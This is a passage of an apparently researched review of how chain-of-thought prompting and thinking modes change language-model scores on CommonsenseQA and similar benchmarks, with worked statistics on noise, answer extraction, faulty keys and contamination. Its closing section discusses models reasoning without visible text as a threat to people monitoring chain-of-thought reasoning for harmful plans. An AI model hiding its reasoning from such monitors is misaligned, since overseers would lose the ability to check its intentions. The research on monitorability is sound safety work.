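On CommonsenseQA, chain of thought lowers the score slightly in all three rows, the same pattern as for the older models. With the standard prompt, turning on thinking mode raises Qwen3 8B's score by only 0.3 points, or four questions. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, the chain-of-thought prompt raises the same model's score from 53.7 to 89.7 percent with thinking mode off.

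The gaps vary more than the table suggests. On two other benchmarks in the same group of tests, they ranged from a gain of 6.9 points to a loss of 22.6 for Qwen3 8B. The standard prompt may also have allowed some reasoning even with thinking off. On GSM8K, Qwen3 8B scored 88.4 percent under those conditions, while none of the 14 models in Sprague and colleagues' tests scored above 63 percent with direct answers, so it probably wrote out its working without being asked. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that several providers' models still write reasoning on multiple-choice questions when thinking mode is off or set to a minimum. If Qwen3 did this on CommonsenseQA too, the gaps in the table understate the difference between reasoning and a true direct answer.

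The closest evidence for larger commercial models comes from questions without answer options. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that should be easy for people but invite a quick wrong answer. One is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. The short distance suggests walking, but returning the car requires driving it there. Thinking mode raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7 to 74.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3 to 80.3 percent.

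These gains are small for questions that seem likely to benefit from a second look, and the effect varied by type of question. Both models improved on questions about what a person really means, GPT-5.4 by 26.7 points and Claude by 33.3. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on simple physics, and Claude lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word or phrase. Each type has only five questions. All these changes are multiples of one fifteenth, which is consistent with three attempts per question, although Tang reports ten. With three attempts, GPT-5.4's loss on physics would be four replies out of fifteen.

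Even without thinking mode, the models in this comparison could write freely before answering. The test therefore measures the effect of extra reasoning, and the effect could be larger against a baseline where models answer with only a single letter.

Reasoning can also change how a model reads ordinary words. People usually take "some of the guests have left" to mean that others are still there, although the sentence would also be literally true if everyone had left. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking made 30 of 40 open models less likely to read "some", "or" or both in this everyday way. But with thinking, Qwen3 8B became 22.2 points more accurate at recognising what a sentence takes for granted. Reasoning could therefore make a commonsense question harder if its answer depends on the usual reading of "some" or "or", and easier if it depends on an unstated assumption.

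None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. The Qwen3 results suggest that the gap on CommonsenseQA has stayed small in at least one newer family, but they come from a single study of open models. It is uncertain whether the gap is also small for the best current models. Their direct scores may already be so close to the limit set by the answer key that CommonsenseQA could not be used to measure much of a gain.

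## When is a gap more than noise or a marking error?

On CommonsenseQA, a gap of one to three points is a net change of about 12 to 37 answers out of 1,221. A difference that small could come from the particular questions in the benchmark, randomness in the model's replies, a program that misreads some answers, or errors in the questions or answer key.

### Comparing the settings question by question

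A model answers the same questions in both settings, so researchers can compare its two results on each question. With n questions, b flips from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the gap and its standard error are:

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Multiplying the gap and its standard error by 100 converts them to percentage points. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary if researchers drew a new set of n similar questions. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the gap is its 95 percent confidence interval. If this interval excludes zero, chance in the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

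Two invented cases with 1,221 questions have the same gap but very different standard errors:

| Wrong to right (b) | Right to wrong (c) | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | −1.2 | 0.95 | −3.1 to +0.6 |
| 5 | 20 | −1.2 | 0.41 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. If reasoning made no overall difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 75 would then occur about 23 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 20 only 0.4 percent of the time.

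Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions usually overstates the uncertainty. For two accuracies near 80 percent, that method gives a standard error for the gap of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,221), or 1.6 points, no matter how few answers changed.

*An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets* (Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues, 2023) reports separate intervals of this kind. GPT-4 answered 198 questions from six benchmarks, scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.71 with direct answers (interval 0.64 to 0.79) and 0.83 with the best of nine reasoning prompts (0.77 to 0.90). The intervals overlap slightly, but a paired comparison could still show a clear difference. However, picking the best of nine prompts after seeing the results makes the gain look larger.

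### Estimating noise when only the accuracies are public

Most papers publish two accuracies but not the number of flips. The accuracies give b − c but not b + c, so the standard error is unknown, though they still set limits on it. A gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors if the total number of flips is below roughly (b − c)² / 3.84. That total cannot exceed the sum of the errors in the two settings, because a question flips only when the model gets it wrong in exactly one of them.

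The table applies both limits to some of the zero-shot CommonsenseQA gaps that Sprague and colleagues found. It assumes the usual 1,221 questions, and its question counts are approximate.

| Model | Gap | Net change in right answers | Gap exceeds noise if flips are below | Most flips possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.4 | −78 | 1,580 | 690 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.0 | −37 | 360 | 450 |
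| Claude 3 Haiku | +1.6 | +20 | 100 | 490 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.4 | −17 | 75 | 410 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −10 | 26 | 320 |

The Llama model's loss exceeds sampling noise regardless of the number of flips. Gemini's loss does too if about 50 of its 209 direct errors remained errors after reasoning, which seems likely. GPT-4o's loss would exceed sampling noise only if there were fewer than 26 flips in the whole benchmark, so we can't distinguish it from zero without the individual answers.

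### Flips that cancel and flips that come from chance

A gap near zero can hide many answers that changed between right and wrong, because gains and losses cancel. In *Focus on Your Question!*, Li, Cao and colleagues found that chain of thought turned a considerable number of right answers to commonsense questions wrong, a problem they named "Toxic CoT".

Some of these flips may have nothing to do with reasoning. If a program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next under the same prompt. Repeated runs make it possible to separate this randomness from a real effect of the setting. For one question, let p be the probability of a right answer in the direct setting and q the probability after reasoning. With one run in each setting, the chance of a flip is

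p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ × [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The term 2p(1 − p) in the brackets is the chance that one of two direct runs is right and the other wrong, and 2q(1 − q) is the same chance for two chain-of-thought runs. So, averaged over all questions, the flip rate between the two settings equals the average flip rate within them plus a remainder that comes from real differences between p and q.

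Suppose 11 percent of questions flip between the settings, 2 percent flip between two direct runs, and 12 percent flip between two chain-of-thought runs. Randomness accounts for (2 + 12) / 2 = 7 of the 11 points, which leaves 4. Reasoning could produce those 4 points by completely reversing the result on 4 percent of questions, or by changing the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points on 16 percent of them, since 0.16 × 0.5² is also 0.04.

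Averaging several runs also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. In this example, the standard error falls from 0.95 points with one run per setting to 0.62 with ten. Further runs could not bring it below 0.57, because the benchmark has only 1,221 questions. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so a repeat run adds no information, but it does not show how close the model came to another answer.

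### Testing many models at once

Sprague and colleagues used a method called the paired bootstrap to test whether chain of thought significantly improved accuracy. In general, it works like this:

1. Draw n questions at random from the benchmark's n questions, allowing repeats, and keep each question's direct and chain-of-thought results together.
2. Calculate the gap for this new set.
3. Repeat many times, and count how often the gap is zero or negative. If this almost never happens, the gain is unlikely to be chance.

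The researchers applied the test to 14 models on 13 datasets in the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense categories, which makes 182 comparisons. With the usual threshold of 5 percent, about nine of these would appear significant by chance if reasoning had no effect. The researchers therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 182 ≈ 0.00027.

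Only 59 comparisons, or about 32 percent, showed a significant gain. Nearly half of these, 26, were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro, where the gains came mainly from maths questions. Another 10 were on StrategyQA and 6 on MuSR, and the remaining 17 were spread over the other datasets.

Such a strict threshold makes small gains very hard to detect. The largest zero-shot gain on CommonsenseQA, Claude 3 Haiku's 1.6 points, could be significant only if fewer than about 30 answers changed between right and wrong. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the true gap is zero. The researchers also tested only for gains, so even Llama 3.1 8B's loss of 6.4 points could not count as significant.

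The results across models do not establish a general loss either. Without examples in the prompt, nine models showed losses and four showed gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27 percent of the time. That figure assumes the models' results are independent, but the models answered the same questions and probably share many errors.

### When the program cannot find the answer

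Statistical tests assume that answers are marked correctly, and this assumption can fail badly. In Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA results, changing the answer phrase raised text-davinci-002's direct accuracy from 12.7 to 54.3 percent but hardly changed its chain-of-thought accuracy, which went from 54.8 to 52.3 percent. The gap therefore went from +42.1 points to −2.0.

With 2,290 questions, the standard error of the +42.1 gap is below 2 points, so the gap is statistically significant. But a model giving readable yes-no answers would have to choose wrongly almost nine times in ten to score 12.7 percent. More likely, most replies contained neither "yes" nor "no" as a separate word, which is what the marking program looked for. If 54.3 percent of readable replies were correct, only about 23 percent of replies were readable. The same change of phrase raised direct accuracy on Coin Flip, another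 yes-no task, from 12.8 to 53.8 percent.

Smaller failures of this kind can determine whether chain of thought scores above or below direct answering on CommonsenseQA. With seven worked examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 81.7 percent with chain of thought and 83.3 percent directly, a gap of −1.6 points. The program could not find an answer in 3.4 percent of the chain-of-thought replies and 0.6 percent of the direct ones.

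Whether these replies matter depends on how Sprague and colleagues scored them. In their results for a MuSR task with 250 questions, 8.4 percent of Gemini's direct replies were unreadable and its score was 55.2 percent. That is exactly 138 out of 250, and no whole number of right answers among the 229 readable replies gives the same percentage. So they must have kept the unreadable replies in the total, and they presumably did the same for CommonsenseQA.

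If unreadable replies counted as wrong, we can estimate what the score would be with perfect extraction:

corrected accuracy = score / (1 − share of unreadable replies)

This assumes that the unreadable replies were right as often as the readable ones. Gemini's accuracy becomes 81.7 / 0.966 = 84.6 percent with chain of thought and 83.3 / 0.994 = 83.8 percent directly, so the gap changes from −1.6 to +0.8. More generally, if a share r of the unreadable replies in both settings were right, the sign reverses when

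81.7 + 3.4r > 83.3 + 0.6r,

that is, when r is above 57 percent. This is quite possible for a model that gets more than 80 percent of questions right, but not certain, because a model may be more likely to give an unclear answer to a hard question.

The researchers may instead have replaced each unreadable reply with a random guess, as they did for two logic datasets in another experiment. In that case, some unreadable replies already count as right, and the corrected gap is only +0.2. Gemini's results don't show whether reasoning helped or hurt.

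The same correction changes several of the largest gaps on CommonsenseQA:

| Model | Worked examples | Direct unreadable (%) | CoT unreadable (%) | Published gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 1.1 | 8.6 | −6.4 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | 0.2 | 2.6 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | none | 0.1 | 2.4 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 1.9 | 2.9 | −5.2 | −4.8 |
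| Qwen 2 7B | seven | 9.9 | 0.0 | +7.4 | −0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | seven | 0.1 | 0.9 | +3.2 | +3.8 |

Most of Llama 3.1 8B's loss and all of Qwen 2 7B's gain could come from unreadable replies. Adjusting for such replies shrinks the average gap from −1.3 to −0.7 points across all 14 models tested without examples, and from +0.8 to +0.1 across the ten tested with examples. By these rough estimates, about half of the average loss without examples and most of the average gain with examples may come from answer extraction.

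Hebenstreit and colleagues instead excluded replies that gave several answers, which the model sometimes produced when the prompt asked it to criticise its own first answer. Excluding these replies can inflate a setting's accuracy if the model tends to give several answers when it is unsure. It is fairer to compare the two settings only on questions that have a readable reply in both, and to report how many questions this leaves out.

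Length limits can also cause errors. Kojima and colleagues stopped most of their models after 128 tokens, so a model whose reasoning ran longer had to answer from an unfinished argument. A direct answer would almost never reach such a limit.

The program can also pick the wrong letter from a reply, and the share of unreadable replies does not include these errors. Checking a random sample by hand does little to rule them out. If 100 replies contain no such error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which is more than most CommonsenseQA gaps. Reading every flip is more efficient, since marking errors change the gap only on questions where the two recorded results differ or should have differed. In the example with 60 gains and 75 losses, this means reading 135 pairs of replies. It would still miss real flips that marking errors had hidden, so checking a sample of the other questions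 is useful too.

### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Even perfect answer extraction cannot fix a faulty answer key. CommonsenseQA's lenient checks let through questions with more than one defensible answer, such as the one about the toy car.

Hebenstreit and colleagues looked through model replies to crowdsourced benchmark questions and found that a sizable share of the questions had no clear best answer. The more advanced models often identified this problem in their reasoning and did not select an answer. The study used only 33 questions from each dataset, too few to estimate CommonsenseQA's error rate reliably.

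In a larger audit, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 15 related benchmarks. They ran several strong models on each benchmark and inspected by hand the questions that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise faulty. For most of the benchmarks, faults in the questions or keys could explain more than half of the models' apparent errors.

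The only commonsense benchmark in this audit was the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of the same kind as WinoGrande. Vendrow and colleagues removed 5 of its 200 questions, or 2.5 percent, and found no wrong keys among the rest. The 2.5 percent may be an underestimate, because their method misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key. The rate also may not apply to CommonsenseQA, where having five options makes it more likely that two are acceptable.

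Some of the remaining errors were the models' own mistakes. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models tested in early 2025 failed to identify "it" as the coffee. High scores on an old benchmark therefore don't show that every remaining error comes from a wrong answer key.

#### How a bad key changes the gap

If a share m of the questions have a bad key, then

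observed gap = (1 − m) × gap on sound questions + m × gap on faulty questions.

Suppose m, the share of questions with a wrong answer key, is 10 percent, and reasoning adds 2 points on sound questions. If both settings score equally on the faulty questions, the observed gap shrinks to +1.8. But a direct answer may follow the same loose association that misled the person who wrote the question, while careful reasoning leads away from it. If direct answers match the wrong key 40 percent of the time and chain of thought only 20 percent, the observed gap is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, so chain of thought scores lower even though it improved the model's answers. If reasoning instead lowered accuracy on sound questions by 1 point, the same faulty questions would widen the observed gap to −2.9.

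Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect even when the answer key is defensible. Suppose 5 percent of questions have two equally good options. A model that must give a letter at once will match the key on about half of them, which adds 2.5 points to its score. If the model reasons first and replies that both options fit, without choosing one, the reply counts as unreadable and earns none of these points, though it may be a sensible response to a bad question.

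#### The ceiling

Faulty questions also put a ceiling on the score a model could reach by always giving the best answer. On CommonsenseQA, the human majority vote scored 88.9 percent, which is only a rough guide to that ceiling. The ceiling could be higher because people make mistakes too, and the small human sample adds uncertainty.

Reasoning can raise a weaker model's accuracy but lower that of a model near the benchmark's ceiling, even if it corrects and spoils answers at the same rates for both. Suppose the ceiling is 90 percent, and reasoning fixes one third of a model's correctable errors but spoils 2 percent of its right answers. A model with 60 percent direct accuracy gains 10 points and loses 1.2, for a gap of +8.8. A model with 87 percent gains only 1 point and loses 1.7, for a gap of −0.7. Small losses for strong models are therefore weak evidence that reasoning affects them differently.

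### Leaked questions

A model may also have seen benchmark questions and their answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. This is a particular risk for CommonsenseQA because researchers mostly report scores on its development set, whose answers are public.

Sprague and colleagues expect memorised answers to help the direct setting more, since a model can repeat an answer without working it out, and this would shrink a positive gap. They argue that their overall conclusions should still hold because they tested small models that can memorise less, included recent benchmarks and ones with low direct scores, and surveyed papers that used older models. CommonsenseQA is neither recent nor difficult, so the benchmarks that are offer little reassurance about it. The small models are more relevant, because most of them showed no gain from reasoning either.

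Contamination can also reverse a gap. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 percent of the questions, and reasoning adds 3 points on the rest. If reasoning leads the model away from a memorised answer one time in ten, the observed gap is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = +0.4 points. If it does so one time in five, the gap is −1.6 points. Leaked explanations could instead enlarge the gap, because a model that has seen a worked solution may reproduce it when asked to reason but fail to recall the answer letter alone.

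Training on a benchmark's questions can raise a model's score well beyond what its general ability would suggest. Google instruction-tuned Flan-T5 on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. Hebenstreit and colleagues found that it beat GPT-3.5-turbo on CommonsenseQA but averaged only 0.45 over all six benchmarks, compared with 0.62.

A set of altered questions can help to separate memorisation from reasoning. Logikon AI's *cot-eval*, a software tool for measuring the effect of chain of thought, uses three scores:

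1. accuracy on the original questions
2. accuracy on altered versions of them
3. accuracy on the altered versions with reasoning added to the prompt

A drop from the first score to the second suggests contamination, although the alterations may also have made the questions harder. A rise from the second score to the third measures the benefit of reasoning.

Adding a fourth score, for the original questions with reasoning, would show how much contamination changes the gap. Suppose a model scores 86 percent directly and 85 percent with reasoning on the original questions, but 80 and 82 percent on the altered ones. The gap changes from −1 to +2 points, as we would expect if memorised answers had raised the direct score more. This change also needs a confidence interval, since it combines the noise from four scores.

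## What does "direct answer" mean for models that reason by default?

When Sprague and colleagues told models from 2023 and 2024 to answer CommonsenseQA questions immediately, the models typically replied with "Answer: " and a letter. Many newer models reason before answering unless the tester prevents it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example of a model that writes an explicit chain of thought before it answers.

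This reasoning may appear in the visible reply or in a separate part that the provider hides. Suppose a tester sends the river question to a hosted model and gets back "Answer: A". The model may have written only that, or it may have first written 400 hidden tokens about cups and waterfalls. In the second case, the letter's probability was p(letter | prompt, reasoning), so the answer belongs to the chain-of-thought setting even though the tester sees only a letter.

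### Thinking modes and effort settings

Developers offer two main controls over this reasoning. Qwen3 has a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, has an effort setting (low, medium or high) that makes the reasoning shorter or longer.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how Qwen3's thinking-mode switch works. In this mode, the model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then writes its reply. When a user turns the mode off, the software puts both markers at the start of the model's turn with nothing between them. Qwen's developers trained the model to respond directly after this empty block.

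The model can still reason in the reply that follows the empty block. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the length of Qwen3 8B's output in both modes on two sets of competition maths problems and on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, thinking off (%) | Accuracy, thinking on (%) | Tokens, thinking off | Tokens, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
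| MATH500 | 82.9 | 92.8 | 958 | 4,384 |
| AIME24 | 24.0 | 63.3 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| GPQA | 47.9 | 59.1 | 1,365 | 7,451 |

A language model acting as judge found reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of the thinking-off replies from three Qwen3 models. However, the researchers' published example prompt asks the model to reason step by step, so the long replies may have followed the instructions. The results show that a thinking-off score is not necessarily a direct-answer score, but not that Qwen3 would ignore a request to answer with only a letter.

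Training on answers with thinking can also make a model reason more when thinking is off. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained copies of one base model on maths answers with thinking, without thinking, or with a mixture of both. On MATH500 with thinking off, the copy trained on the mixture wrote 2,971 tokens per problem and scored 77.4 percent, while the copy trained only on answers without thinking wrote 430 tokens and scored 53.1 percent. Two models with thinking off may therefore reason by very different amounts.

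*Thinking Inertia* offers a way to measure this. It separates each reply into the answer and any visible text before it, then calculates two rates:

- the empty-thinking rate, the percentage of replies that contain nothing but the answer
- the explicit inference rate, the percentage in which the text before the answer contains a step of reasoning about the question

The phrase "The answer is" lowers the first rate without raising the second. A language model labels whether the text contains reasoning, and its labels matched those of human annotators 98.8 percent of the time on average.

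With thinking off, visible reasoning was least common on yes-or-no questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned visibly in 99.9 percent of its open-ended replies. Models were also more likely to give only an answer when the researchers rewrote the same question to include candidate answers. CommonsenseQA's lettered format should therefore make direct answers more likely, but does not guarantee them.

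### Ways of enforcing a direct answer

The simplest method is an instruction such as "Give only the letter." It works with any model and leaves the rest of the test unchanged, but the model may not comply. *Thinking Inertia* tested a strict instruction of this kind on open-ended questions, using five models with thinking fully disabled. On average, the share of answer-only replies rose from near zero to only about 40 percent, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions stayed relatively stable. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also cites cases where models kept reasoning after being told to answer directly, or after the prompt had given them the correct answer.

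A tester can instead write the start of the model's reply, for example "The answer is (", and let the model continue from there. If the next token is a letter, no written reasoning can have influenced it. The method requires control over the model's turn, which hosted services do not always allow. A model whose training almost always placed reasoning before the answer may also score lower because the format is unfamiliar, in which case the score understates its knowledge.

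A one-token limit prevents the model from writing visible reasoning before its answer, but the single token may be "The" or "Answer" instead of a letter. The marking program would then count a formatting habit as a wrong answer. If the limit also covers hidden reasoning, a model that starts by thinking would use its one token before it reached an answer. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, counted reasoning and answer tokens towards the same limit.

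Restricted output solves the problem of unreadable replies. The program ignores every token except the option letters and takes the most probable of them:

P(L | only letters allowed) = P(L) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D) + P(E))

If the program applies this to the first token of the model's output, it always gets a letter and the model writes no reasoning. But suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 96 percent, B 2 percent, A 1 percent and the other three letters 1 percent between them. The program records B with an apparent confidence of 50 percent, although the five letters had a total probability of only 4 percent. This method picks the same letter as first-token scoring, so it can misrepresent the model's answer in the same way.

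Turning thinking off keeps the model in a mode its developers trained it for, but the model may still reason in the visible reply. Setting effort to the minimum guarantees less, because it can still allow some reasoning. With a hosted model, the tester also has to rely on the provider to carry out the request. For example, Duan and colleagues requested no reasoning from two GPT-6 models through OpenAI's interface, but could not watch them run as they could with open models on their own machines.

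The strongest way to get a direct answer from an open model is to turn thinking off and then either supply the start of the reply or restrict the output. With a hosted model, a tester can turn thinking off, ask for only the answer letter, and check the length of the reply, the response time, and the number of reasoning tokens if the provider reports it.

### The Wharton study

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton School, compared models that reason by default with models that do not. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times under each of three prompts:

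- The direct prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking.
- The step-by-step prompt added "Think step by step."
- The default prompt added nothing and also dropped the instruction about how to format the answer.

Among the models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. Many of these models already reasoned when given no instruction, so comparing "Think step by step" with that default prompt would have understated the effect of reasoning.

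The step-by-step prompt also made some models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model answered correctly in all 25 trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points on this measure, GPT-4o did not change significantly, and the other three models declined. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, or 34 questions.

Average accuracy can rise while this stricter score falls, because even a small chance of error on each trial makes 25 right answers in a row much less likely. Suppose that with direct answers a model is always right on 40 of 100 questions and has a 20 percent chance of being right on each of the other 60. It averages 52 percent and gets 40 questions right in all 25 trials. If reasoning changes the chance to 98 percent on the first 40 questions and 45 percent on the other 60, the average rises to 66 percent. But the chance of answering one of the first 40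 correctly in all 25 trials is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent, so the model gets about 24 questions right in every trial.

For the reasoning models, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These differences probably don't measure the effect of CoT, because the models seem to have reasoned even when given the direct prompt. Asking for steps added 10 to 20 seconds, an increase of 20 to 80 percent, so the direct replies must have taken at least 12.5 seconds (10 / 0.8), far longer than a model needs to output a one-letter answer. The comparison mainly shows that asking a model to reason adds little when it already does so by default.

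GPQA Diamond questions test expert science and may require a calculation or several linked facts, so the size of these gains does not carry over to commonsense questions. The models are also more than a year old. But the problem with the direct prompt could affect a CommonsenseQA test of any model with hidden reasoning.

### Thinking on and off for ordinary commonsense questions

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* found that turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3 8B's CommonsenseQA score by only 0.3 points, but the replies with thinking off may have contained reasoning. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) enforced direct answers more firmly by ending the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:". It tested seven datasets, including CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA.

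They also calculated the score of an ideal system that uses thinking only when the direct answer is wrong. It fails only on questions that the model gets wrong in both settings, so we can work out the flips from its score. The table gives percentages of all questions in the seven datasets.

| Model | Direct | Thinking | Ideal system | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54.1 | 79.9 | 85.0 | 30.9 | 5.1 |
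| Qwen3 8B | 57.8 | 79.1 | 83.8 | 26.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.8 | 83.8 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 4.1 |

Thinking changed 4 to 5 percent of the answers from right to wrong, though some of these changes are probably random because the models sampled their tokens. GPT-OSS 20B has the lowest direct score but a slightly higher thinking score than Qwen3 8B. GPT-OSS 20B has no setting for turning reasoning off, so forcing a direct answer may have lowered its score more.

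The large overall gains come partly from maths, where direct accuracy was very low. On CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, the ideal system needed thinking on only about a quarter of the questions, because the direct answers to the rest were already right. One example asks where you would put a glass after drinking from it. The model chose the dishwasher directly, and chose it again after ruling out other options in its reasoning.

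Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy on easy questions. *ARM* (2025) describes a CommonsenseQA question that a model got wrong with a long chain of thought and right with a shorter format. In its tests of 7-billion-parameter models, a version that relied heavily on long reasoning became less accurate on simpler tasks as its replies grew longer.

Thinking has a less uniform effect on questions about what people mean or feel. *PerSo* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on persuasive conversations. Thinking raised the 397-billion-parameter model's accuracy on emotions from 41.0 to 48.75 percent, but lowered the 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy on intentions from 73.75 to 66.5 percent. *PerSo* attributes the gain on emotions to the subtle cues those questions depend on. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, thinking made Qwen3 8B 17.5 points more accurate at interpreting indirect answers, such as a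 reply that implies "no" without saying it. Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters also improved significantly on figurative language.

These gains are much larger than the usual gap on CommonsenseQA. To interpret an indirect answer, the model has to make an inference from context, whereas it can often answer a CommonsenseQA question about where a glass goes by recalling a common association. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found a similar contrast when it tested Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 law school entrance questions. Thinking added 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 on reading comprehension.

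### Trick questions

Tang wrote the BrainBench questions so that the first association is wrong. In one, a rental car has to be driven back even though the return is just across the street. Further thought gives the model a chance to find the catch. On an ordinary question, the most familiar association is often right, and when it is, further thought can only confirm it or lead the model away from it.

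Thinking should therefore help more on BrainBench, but Tang found gains of only about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and these did not carry over to a Chinese translation of the same questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | English, standard | English, thinking | Chinese, standard | Chinese, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 80.0 |

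In Chinese, thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 points and Claude's by 3.3. The language may have changed how thinking affects the models, but with only 100 questions, all four differences could also be mostly noise. Thinking did not make the English answers much more dependable either. The number of questions a model got right on every attempt rose from 63 to 64 for GPT-5.4 and from 71 to 74 for Claude.

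Even on questions with the same kind of trap, thinking affects models differently. On questions where an object has to be physically present, like the rental car, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 6.7. There are only five questions of each kind, too few to show which traps thinking helps a model avoid.

### Direct scores as a measure of unwritten reasoning

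If a model writes nothing before its answer, any reasoning happened inside its layers. Researchers therefore use direct scores on difficult problems to estimate how much a model can work out without writing it down. This matters for safety because people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans, and they learn less from that check if the model can do the same reasoning without writing it. The question drew wider attention in September 2026, when safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

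Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model has a lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. For a text with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]).

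A model's perplexity is 4 if it gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer draganover collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. Knowledge could explain some of this correlation, since a model that predicts text better has probably also learned more facts it can recall.

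The OpenAI researchers found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. One possible example is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. draganover cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If a model runs its L layers K times, it can use up to L × K sequential steps, rather than L, to produce a direct answer without writing any reasoning tokens.

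Further training can raise direct scores too. Duan and colleagues let a model reason, recorded the probabilities it gave the answer options after reasoning, and trained it to give the same probabilities at its first answer token. They used no answer key or stronger model. The table gives percent accuracy on the 10,938 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in their benchmark, which covers many fields.

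| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Trained to answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 61.4 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 73.8 | 79.5 | 79.2 |

After training, both models did about as well in a single step as the originals did with thinking. The models may have learned to do more of the reasoning internally, or to recognise which kinds of answer that reasoning usually leads to. Part of the gain could also come from the format, because the trained models always gave a valid option, while the originals sometimes gave invalid replies, which were counted as wrong.

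A direct-answer score can measure unwritten reasoning only if the model wrote no reasoning. For instance, Qwen3 8B scored 88.4 percent on GSM8K with thinking off, but that score would be misleading evidence of unwritten reasoning, because accuracy on the same benchmark was very low when Lewis-Lim and colleagues enforced direct answers.

Commonsense questions are weak evidence of unwritten reasoning even when the test prevents writing, because a model can often recall the answer. Let k be the share of questions it can answer by recall, u the share of the rest that it can work out internally, and c the chance of guessing correctly. Then

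direct accuracy = k + (1 − k) × [u + (1 − u) × c].

Suppose a model can recall the answers to 80 percent of CommonsenseQA questions and guesses the rest. With five options per question, it scores 84 percent. If it learns to work out half of the remaining questions, its score rises to 92 percent. But it would also reach 92 percent if it learned to recall 90 percent of the answers and still guessed the rest, so we can't tell from the score which ability improved.

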